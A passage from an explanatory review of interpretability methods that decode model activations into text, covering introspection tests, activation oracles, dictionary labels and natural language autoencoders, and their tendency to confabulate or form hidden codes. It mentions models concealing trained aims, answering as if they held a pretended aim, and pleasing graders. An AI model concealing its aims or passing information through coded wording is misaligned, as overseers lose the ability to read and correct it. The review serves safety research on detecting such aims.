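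Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided the problem by asking where the injection was. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which. Three open models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A bias towards "yes" can't explain this accuracy. Injecting random directions of the same length left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result either. However, Zou and colleagues had selected the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, and the models also reported a position in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection.

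*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a different objection, that the original experiment can't separate "someone altered my activations" from "something is odd here" because both are true in exactly the same trials. The paper adds trials in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell manipulated prompts from injections. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and causes the report.

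Who is right about the word may not matter to a developer looking for hidden aims. An injected concept is out of place in its context, and the models seem to react to that mismatch. An aim acquired in training could be active in every relevant conversation, so it may not register as unusual. A model could therefore be very good at detecting injections and still be unable to report its usual aims.

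Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to detect interventions in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the models' reports separated altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zou and colleagues, whose models were in the same size range, but Ferrara intervened on ordinary benchmark questions and did not select concepts that the models were good at detecting. In two of the models, a probe on the same activations detected the intervention with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations did contain information about it.

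### Why researchers turned to training

Untrained methods take little compute, and they can produce a description that nobody thought to look for. But someone has to choose the prompt, the layer and the strength, and a bad choice can still give a fluent answer. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tried to fix this without training the explainer. Their method has the model propose candidate concepts, then ranks them by how well they match the activation. They tested it on prompts where the model has to infer an unstated concept, such as "black hole", to reach an answer, such as "event horizon". The better of two versions ranked the unstated concept in the top ten for 54.5% of prompts. Most misses happened because the model never proposed the right concept.

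Other results suggest the models can do more than their answers show. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, signs of the injection were strong in the later layers but faded in the last two or three. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a version of Gemma3-27B without chat training claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the false alarms stopped after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But chat training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from the chat version of Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

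A little training helped even more. Adding a trained vector to Gemma raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from training, without increasing false alarms. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report interventions, and it correctly identified all 100 runs altered with directions absent from its training, as well as all 100 unaltered runs. Training also helps with describing features. An explainer trained by Li and colleagues scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for SelfIE. Researchers can easily write correct training answers for injected concepts because they chose the concepts, but they have no record of the correct answer for an activation from an ordinary run.

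## Where do the correct answers for training a decoder come from?

Researchers usually train a decoder on examples that each contain an activation, a question and the right answer. Li and colleagues express the aim of this training as a formula. If a procedure $T$ supplies the answer to a question $q$ about the target model $\mathcal{M}$, training adjusts the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(T(\mathcal{M},q)\mid q)\big].$$

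The explainer scores better on this measure when it makes the supplied answers more probable, whether or not they are true. An ideal $T$ would take an activation and return its meaning, but anyone who had it wouldn't need a decoder. Natural language autoencoders avoid the problem by training on reconstruction. For other decoders, researchers have to take answers from something they can already check, such as the target model's input text or what the model did next.

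### Answers from the text

One way to know something about an activation is to choose what the model reads. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) placed an instruction before a conversation, for example telling the assistant to act like a pirate. They saved the target model's activations and trained a decoder to answer questions about the instruction, such as what tone the assistant would take. They did not give the decoder the text of the instruction. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the answers, and the dataset has 16,732 examples.

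A decoder that received the activations from the instruction could learn to copy the words back. So in some examples, Pan and colleagues gave it only the activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. Attention can carry information about the instruction forward to those positions, and the decoder has to find it there.

The answers correctly describe the instruction in the prompt, but the target model may not have carried that instruction forward to the position where the researchers saved the activation. If it didn't, training still rewards the decoder for answering "like a pirate", which the decoder can do only by guessing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for what an activation contains, and *LatentQA* calls its dataset "pseudo-labeled" in the abstract.

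Existing collections of labelled text offer many more examples. Karvonen and colleagues turned seven of them into yes/no questions on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and factual truth. For instance, the target model reads "The city of Paris is in Italy", and the decoder gets an activation from near the end of the sentence and is asked whether the statement is true. For most of the collections, they made questions with the answer "no" by swapping in a wrong label, such as asking whether a science article is about sports.

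These answers describe the sentence, and the target model may have understood it differently. If the target wrongly believed that Paris is in Italy, the training answer would still be "no", and training would penalize a decoder that accurately reported the belief. Training on such answers could therefore produce a human simulator, like the reporter in the example of the guarded diamond.

The answers can also come from the text itself, without any labelling. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from passages in web pages and chatbot conversations, and trained the decoder to predict the words just before or after each passage. Any text can be used this way, so they can make as many examples as they like.

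Predicting earlier words teaches the decoder what an activation preserves of the earlier text. Predicting later words is less straightforward, because a web page's writer chose the next words and the target model may have predicted different ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future training could use text generated by the target model.

### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues combined all three kinds of question to train activation oracles. Each training example works as follows:

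1. Run the target model on a text and save one or more activations from a layer 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the model. Each depth supplies a third of the examples.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question. With three activations from layer 18 of a film review, the prompt would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
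3. Run the oracle on this prompt. At its layer 1, add each saved activation to the placeholder's own, rescaled to the same length by the formula given earlier.
4. Adjust the oracle's weights to make the correct answer more probable.

If the placeholder's activation has length 10 and the saved one has length 200, the oracle receives the saved activation scaled down to length 10. This lets it accept activations from different layers, and differences between activations, without anyone choosing a strength for each. Choosing that strength was a persistent difficulty for the untrained methods.

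Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation. Karvonen and colleagues tried this at layer 1, but activations grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding to the placeholder's activation.

Of the roughly one million training examples, 600,000 involve predicting neighbouring words, 336,000 are yes/no questions and 64,000 are questions about a hidden instruction. In two-thirds of the yes/no examples, the oracle gets only one activation, since with activations from a whole passage it could often reconstruct the text and answer from that. The single activation's position varies from one to five tokens from the end because oracles trained on a fixed position generalised poorly.

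Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original weights alone. With the adapter switched off, the same model serves as the target, so they could compute activations as needed without storing them. An oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 chip-hours on the newer H200. They also trained an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, but adjusted all the weights and used activations from only one middle layer.

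They then tested whether the oracle benefits from more kinds of question or just from more examples. They trained one version of the Qwen3-8B oracle on 400,000 examples about hidden instructions and yes/no questions. They trained another on the same number of examples, but 60% of these were about neighbouring words, which left far fewer with a question and a written answer. The second version still did better on most tests. An oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall.

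More data and more variety therefore both seem to help, at least for this model. But the experiment added only one new task, predicting neighbouring words, so the benefit of variety could come from that task alone. That would be convenient, because its examples need no labelling.

Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. Training examples whose answers are missing from the activation make this worse, since "I can't tell" would count as a mistake.

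### Answers from the model's behaviour

If the target model acts as though something is true, a researcher can use that behavior as evidence of what the model believes. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* to train decoders that report what a model assumes about its user.

There are 80 attributes, such as the user's age group or how often the user exercises. For example, one prompt tells the target model that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The target model answers twice. GPT-4.1-mini reads each answer and estimates which exercise frequency the target model assumed. The average of these estimates is the *revealed belief*, a probability $p(a)$ for each possible value $a$.

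They kept an example only if the value stated in the prompt, $a^*$, passed two tests:

$$\arg\max_a\, p(a) = a^*, \qquad p(a^*) > p_{\text{baseline}}(a^*) + 0.01.$$

The baseline is the same probability when the prompt contains no information about the user. It accounts for the models' strong defaults, such as assuming that a user lives in the United States. The filtered set had 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for Llama-3.1-70B.

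Because the filter depends on the target model's behavior, it removes cases where the model ignored a fact in the prompt. But it also removes cases where the model believed something different from what the prompt stated. In every remaining example, reading the prompt would give the same answer as reading the model's internal state, so the examples can't teach the decoder which of the two to do.

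A test on real conversations is more informative, because there the model is sometimes wrong about the user. The decoder's answers about gender matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the target model's revealed belief 73% of the time. This suggests that the decoder recovers something about the model's assumption, but a decoder that starts as a copy of the target could also share its stereotypes and make the same wrong guess from the text. The test covers only the smaller Llama model, and it covers only gender because Choi and colleagues couldn't find unbiased follow-up questions for the other attributes. When they asked for a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always a woman.

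In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the target model's behaviour as the main training signal. Their decoder learns to predict what the model will do from its activations, and they then fine-tune the decoder on the questions about users. This approach is useful because researchers can record behaviour without first deciding what an activation means.

Revealed beliefs are much less useful for training a decoder to detect hidden aims. A model has little reason to conceal its guess about how often someone exercises, so its calorie advice is good evidence of what it assumed. But a model that conceals an aim would answer follow-up questions as if it had a different one, and a decoder trained on those answers would learn to report the pretended aim.

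### Answers from experiments on the model

Researchers can also intervene on the target model and use the result as the answer. Li and colleagues did this in two ways.

For the first, they used activation patching on short factual sentences. The target model reads "Paris is the capital of" and would next produce "France". They replace its activations at one word, across a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output will change and, if so, to what. They balanced the examples so that the output changed about half the time and an explainer couldn't do well by always giving the same answer.

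They also deleted part of the input. They added a line with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: A", to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether the target model changed its answer when they removed the line. The explainer has to predict that result, which requires distinguishing a model that chose A because of the hint from one that would have chosen A anyway.

These answers are more trustworthy than most because they record what happened in an experiment on the target model. They also concern causes, which is useful because a claim about an aim is partly a claim about what causes behaviour. But each answer covers only one intervention. To get similar answers about an unknown aim, a researcher would need to know which activation to replace. Deleting part of the input doesn't help if the model acquired the aim in training, because the aim is then in the weights rather than the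 prompt.

### Dictionary labels

Researchers have already labeled millions of sparse autoencoder features in a few words each, and these labels can serve as training answers. The decoder receives a feature's direction and learns to write its label.

Li and colleagues call the model that predicts a feature's activity from a candidate label a *simulator*. Let $a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle$ be the actual activity of feature $v$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of a text $x$, and let $\hat a(x,t,E)$ be the simulator's prediction from description $E$. Their labelling method picks the description

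$$T_{\text{feat}}(\mathcal{M},v,\ell) = \arg\max_E\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,\ell,t),\,\hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{corr}_t$ is the correlation across the tokens of a text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over many texts. Suppose the target model reads "Mia flew from Tokyo to Paris" and the candidate descriptions are "city names" and "travel". With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

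| | Mia | flew | from | Tokyo | to | Paris | Correlation with actual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "city names" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.40 |

The method would choose "city names", but "capital cities" would score just as well on this sentence, since Tokyo and Paris are both capitals. A text that mentions New York could separate the two. The method can identify the right description only if someone has proposed it and its predictions differ from those of the other candidates on the tested texts.

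A high correlation also shows only where a feature is active. If a feature is active on passages about lying, "deception" is a good label by this measure, but the feature may not be active when the model itself lies, or help cause the lie.

### How noisy are the labels?

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues took labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, and used the simulator to score explanations. The labels reached an average correlation of only 0.43 with the features' actual activity. Some of that shortfall may come from the simulator's mistakes, but many of the labels are also poor.

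Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, checked 200 randomly chosen features of Gemma-3-27B and their Neuronpedia labels by hand. For 155 of the features, the passages where the feature was most active had no coherent pattern, so no short label could have described them well. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The sample came from a single layer, and other dictionaries may be better or worse.

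Meng and colleagues responded by filtering the labels before training on them. A separate model, Qwen3-30B, looked at up to 12 passages for each feature. It rated how consistent the pattern was and how specific the label was, and judged how many passages the label fitted. Features that passed went through a stricter second round. To be used in training, a feature needed at least 4 out of 5 on both ratings, and its label had to fit at least 87.5% of the passages. Meng and colleagues then read 50 of the surviving feature-label pairs and found that the labels generally fitted.

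They trained copies of Gemma models to write the label when given only the feature's direction. The best version was trained on 48,000 pairs. On 1,000 unseen features that had passed the same filter, a judge accepted 52.3% of its explanations as matching the Neuronpedia label, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model. Training on only 1,500 pairs raised the rate to 36.4%. Apparently the model needs only a little training to start describing features, which fits with the success of untrained methods on some features.

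The match rate is a weak measure of truth. The judge accepted descriptions that were broader or narrower than the label, or strongly and directly associated with it. The judge was also the Qwen model that had decided which labels were good enough to keep. Meng and colleagues warn that the labels are not established ground truth, because another model inferred them from example passages.

Filtering also means that the decoder learns only from features with a clear pattern. If the sample of 200 is typical, most features don't have one. The trained model will produce a short description for those features too, and it has had no training examples of reporting that a feature has no clear meaning.

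A decoder can still be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Neuronpedia describes one Gemma feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The trained model described it as "forever", the word the feature consistently responds to. Li and colleagues found similar cases when they read 100 of their explainer's outputs that a judge had scored as completely wrong. They attributed 43.5% of these scores to errors in the dictionary label and about 27% to errors by the explainer. The rest came from mistakes by the judge or from features that were active too rarely to describe. In one case where the label was wrong, the feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described these as marking contrasts, but the label mentioned technical terms about computing.

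This can happen when the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to each other. A decoder trained on thousands of labels can't learn a rule that predicts random mistakes, so it mostly learns what the good labels have in common. Consistent mistakes are worse because the decoder can learn them. If the model that writes the labels always describes the topic of a passage and misses how the target model uses the feature, the decoder will learn to do the same, and training it on more of these labels won't help.

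Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding dictionary labels to the training of activation oracles. They spent about $1,000 to have GPT-5 mini label features of Qwen3-8B, kept around 45,000 labels that passed an automatic test, and wrote four yes/no questions about each. In a separate task, the oracle had to predict the passages that most strongly activated a feature. The oracle became much better at describing features but hardly improved, and sometimes got slightly worse, at finding what models had been trained to hide. They left the dictionary data out of the final version.

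### What would count as the right answer about a goal?

The sources of answers differ in how much they depend on the target model. If every model that reads a text would get the same training answer, a decoder can learn to give that answer by working out what the text was. The sources also differ in how close they come to a goal:

| Source of the answer | Could the answer differ between target models reading the same text? | Closest it comes to a goal |
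|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | No | A goal stated in the prompt |
| Yes/no questions about a text | No | Very little, since the questions concern facts and language |
| Neighbouring words | Only if the target model wrote the text | A goal mentioned in the text |
| User attributes | Yes, but the filter keeps only answers that match the prompt | An assumption that affects the reply |
| Activation patching | Yes | The effect of one replaced activation |
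| Deleting part of the input | Yes | Whether a hint caused an answer |
| Dictionary labels | Yes, since each model has its own features | A feature active on text about a goal |

All of these answers come from something a researcher could already see or measure, and none is a verified label of a goal the model acquired by itself. Pan and colleagues class 4,670 of their examples as goals, but each is an instruction in a prompt, so the model has just read a description of what it is supposed to do. A goal acquired in training may never appear in any text the model reads, and the model may represent it differently from an instructed one.

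Researchers could plant an aim by fine-tuning a model and use the intended aim as the correct answer. This would bring the training examples closer to the cases that matter, but the aim the model acquires can differ from the intended one. Atkinson and colleagues saw this difference partway through training their model to choose products, and could measure it from the model's choices. Measuring it would be harder if the model had a reason to conceal its aim.

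Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original target models, then applied them to fine-tuned versions with planted secrets, so the oracles had to generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, lists generalisation among the technical challenges for LatentQA. When a developer asks a decoder whether a model is trying to please its grader, the decoder has to extrapolate from training questions about pirates, film reviews and neighbouring words, and the developer has no correct answer to check the reply against.

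## Can a decoder be trained without labels?

The decoders in the previous section all learned from known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* learns mainly from reconstruction, which needs no answers. Its verbalizer describes an activation, its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and the verbalizer's reward depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method, whose verbalizer is first trained much like an activation oracle.

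A description could mention an aim that no one suspected, because nobody has to think of the right question first. But a description can earn the reward without being true.

### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the target model. Suppose the activation comes from the line break in the carrot couplet. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and a special token marks where the vector should go. The researchers rescale the activation to a fixed length and replace that token's embedding with it. The embedding is the list of numbers that would normally enter the first layer for that token. In the versions they released for open models, the fixed length is much greater than an ordinary embedding's. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the later layers that can process it. The verbalizer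 then writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, without the couplet, inside a short fixed prompt. A learned linear map then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess $R(z)$.

Before measuring errors, the researchers rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. Training reduces the average squared error over many activations $h$ and the descriptions $z$ that the verbalizer $V$ samples for them:

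$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. For example, if that error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means its reconstruction is perfect.

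Untrained copies can't do either job, so the researchers first train both on the guesses by Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, which serve as labels of a kind. In one example, Opus read a passage about arrests at the Korean royal court in 1519 that breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". It guessed that a model would be completing the title, predicting an account of the next day's cabinet meeting and keeping to the style of a formal history. The verbalizer learns to write this guess from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess. This *warm start* typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

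The researchers then drop the guesses and train the two models together. Each step works as follows:

1. Collect a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make the descriptions with smaller errors more likely.
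5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The fourth step uses reinforcement learning, because the verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples. For the open models, the researchers compare several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

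The FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, training for a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100s raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a later use of the recipe on Qwen3.6-27B, which began with a warm start on descriptions from an existing autoencoder for a smaller model. The FVE was about 0.60 after the warm start and about 0.75 at the end of training.

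### What else could earn a high score?

The loss doesn't require the description to be in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while their FVE went up. The two models could also develop a code that looks like English but has words the reconstructor interprets differently from their ordinary meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in the paraphrasing and translation tests described earlier. Shuffling a description's bullet points made little difference to the FVE either, and these losses didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory statements or cut the description to two or three sentences. They expected this because both changes remove information. The drop after removing contradictory statements also suggests that such statements can help the reconstructor.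 If so, the reward does little to discourage the verbalizer from contradicting itself.

The verbalizer could also score well by copying the input text. The researchers limit descriptions to under 500 tokens and train on longer texts, so it can't copy everything, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences. Even a short quotation can earn a high score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for finished autoencoders, though on different models.

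Two other researchers tested whether the descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B contained a private code. Dingeto's score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.75 when he paraphrased the descriptions and to 0.04 when he masked their content words. Denamganaï had predicted a private code but didn't find one. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different conversation would have. But about 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far, and their wording didn't distinguish them from the rest.

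Paraphrasing can't rule out the Alignment Research Center's harder case, where the choice of claims is itself the code. Dingeto found codes of that kind in an experiment with small models trained on stories built from a template, where he knew what each activation could contain. Each story names a character, a place and an object, and only later an activity and something that the character finds. He read the activation before the activity and the found item appeared, so it couldn't contain either.

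In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described Mia at the market with a mirror, who then paints and finds a shell. Dingeto changed each of these words in turn and measured the drop in the score:

| Word in the description | Word in the story | Drop in score when he changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
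| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The description scored 0.94, yet the reconstructor depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. The reconstructor can't have been using "paint" as information about the activity, since the model hadn't reached that part of the story, so the word must have conveyed something else.

Codes like this appeared in all five of his standard training runs. To confirm that they were specific to the verbalizer and reconstructor trained together, he passed the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The new reconstructor still used the true claims, but it depended on only 8% to 23% of the coded words, compared with 53% to 89% for the original. The models were tiny and the vocabulary was closed, so the result shows that ordinary reconstruction training can produce such codes, but not how often it does in large models.

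### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions written by their Opus 4.6 autoencoder and compare them with the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person, work or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real source on the subject that the passage never mentions.

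They had expected false claims to become rarer with training, since deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. False claims related to the text also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject. If it responded to truth, false claims should count against a description whether or not they were related to the text.

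*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims became more common as the FVE rose. For the four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6 because the judge and the definition of a claim differed. The measure checks claims only against the text, so it could count a correct statement about the model's plans as unsupported.

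Still, the same descriptions were informative enough that a judge could use them alone to pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example helps explain how both results can hold. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description says that the text is giving someone's real name, but variously calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

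The activation may not contain the name. In the released Qwen autoencoder, Dingeto found that a probe recovered specific facts from an activation only about a third as well as the general meaning of the text. An invented name can still help with reconstruction because it indicates what kind of phrase the target model was processing. Writing "a name I can't identify" might convey the same information without inventing a name, but the reward doesn't favour it.

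### How does a false claim survive the score?

Changing "trademark" to "copyright" barely affected the reconstruction in Denamganaï's experiment, and some geometry explains why.

The conversation in that example is about trademark compliance, and its description makes nine claims. On average, the reconstruction from an original description points 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees. If it moved straight away from the true activation, the error would rise to 23.6 degrees, which would be easy to detect. But an activation in this model has 3,584 dimensions, so there are thousands of other directions in which the reconstruction can move. The measured movement was nearly at right angles to the existing error. The old error and the movement are then roughly the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new error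 is the long side:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06.$$

A light paraphrase that kept the claims true raised the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Going by these averages, a false description in the original words would score better than a true one in slightly different words.

Denamganaï concludes that the descriptions are good for *identification* (telling which activation a description belongs to) but poor for *discrimination* (telling a true account of an activation from a false one). The original description gave a better reconstruction than a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons, which covered 40 conversations with eight alternatives each. When the alternatives differed from the original in only one claim, the original won just 60% of comparisons, as mentioned earlier. With two or four changed claims, it won between 56% and 65%.

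The reconstructor also matched descriptions to the correct one of 40 activations about 95% of the time, whether it was given the changed descriptions or the originals. A developer who tests an autoencoder this way would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the descriptions' individual claims are true.

This experiment probably makes discrimination look worse than it is, because Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's original description as true, and many claims in such descriptions are false. If the original description contained "trademark" and the conversation was about patents, changing the word to "copyright" would only replace one false claim with another, and we shouldn't expect the score to favour either. Some of the comparisons may have been like this. The experiment also used a single autoencoder and only 35 conversations with a usable one-claim change.

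Dingeto's figure of about 2% comes from the same released autoencoder and many more claims. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and counted a claim as *grounded* if the change lowered the score by more than a set threshold. The grounded share ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold. He considers this a lower bound, because in a separate check the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the true share is several times higher, most specific claims could be changed without much effect on the score.

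### What if the training starts from false descriptions?

If reconstruction favoured true descriptions, training should be able to correct false starting ones. The experiment mentioned earlier, which started from entirely implausible descriptions, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers told Claude to work out what a model would be thinking about and then write something related but false. For a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

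After the warm start, the autoencoder trained on these falsehoods had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. But the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the autoencoder trained on falsehoods, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the normal one.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and a few true details like that may be enough for a good reconstruction. In support of this, an autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, which was about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods themselves may have been informative. If Claude invents different things for different texts, a reconstructor can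 learn which inventions go with which texts.

Training did remove useless claims. In another run, the researchers ended every starting description with the same sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. Training therefore gives some protection against an irrelevant habit inherited from Claude, but not against a false claim that varies with the text.

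These tests all concern claims that a reader could check against the text. Claims about what the model is doing have the same problem and are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld give an example. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If the second part instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reward would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. The text wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since it contains the apologetic words in both cases. Showing that the model was softening bad news would require intervening on the model, such as by steering it with an edited description.

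### Making false claims less common

The simplest remedy does not change the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of a text and give more weight to claims that recur, since true claims recur more often. This helps with details that the verbalizer invents afresh each time, but less with a consistent bias, because the same mistake would recur too. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each activation needs a description of around 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

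Sampling several descriptions and keeping the best one doesn't help much. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. He also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had mostly learned to arrange its sentences differently.

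Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that squared error can fail to reward information that is both true and useful. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach with a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average of the four is zero, so the lowest error without a description is 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the lowest error is still 2. The description is true and informative and earns nothing.

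In their version, called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, $x = ah + b\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. It has to estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, "horizontal" now settles the matter. The reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

$$\text{reward} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda.$$

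Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, so the range runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. In the example, saying "horizontal" raises the reward by about $\log 2$, the information gained by ruling out half the possibilities.

They compared Flow-NLA with the standard method on the same three models:

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Judge picks the real continuation |
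|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 97.6% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 96.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 96.0% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 95.4% |

The descriptions remained about as informative, and false claims became less common, but in every case the text still did not support most of the claims. The argument about left and right explains why the old reward misses some information, but not why the new one should discourage falsehoods, and Lek and colleagues say the new reward may still encourage unsupported wording. So the improvement is an experimental finding with little theory behind it, and it may not carry over to larger models.

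### Rewarding accurate claims directly

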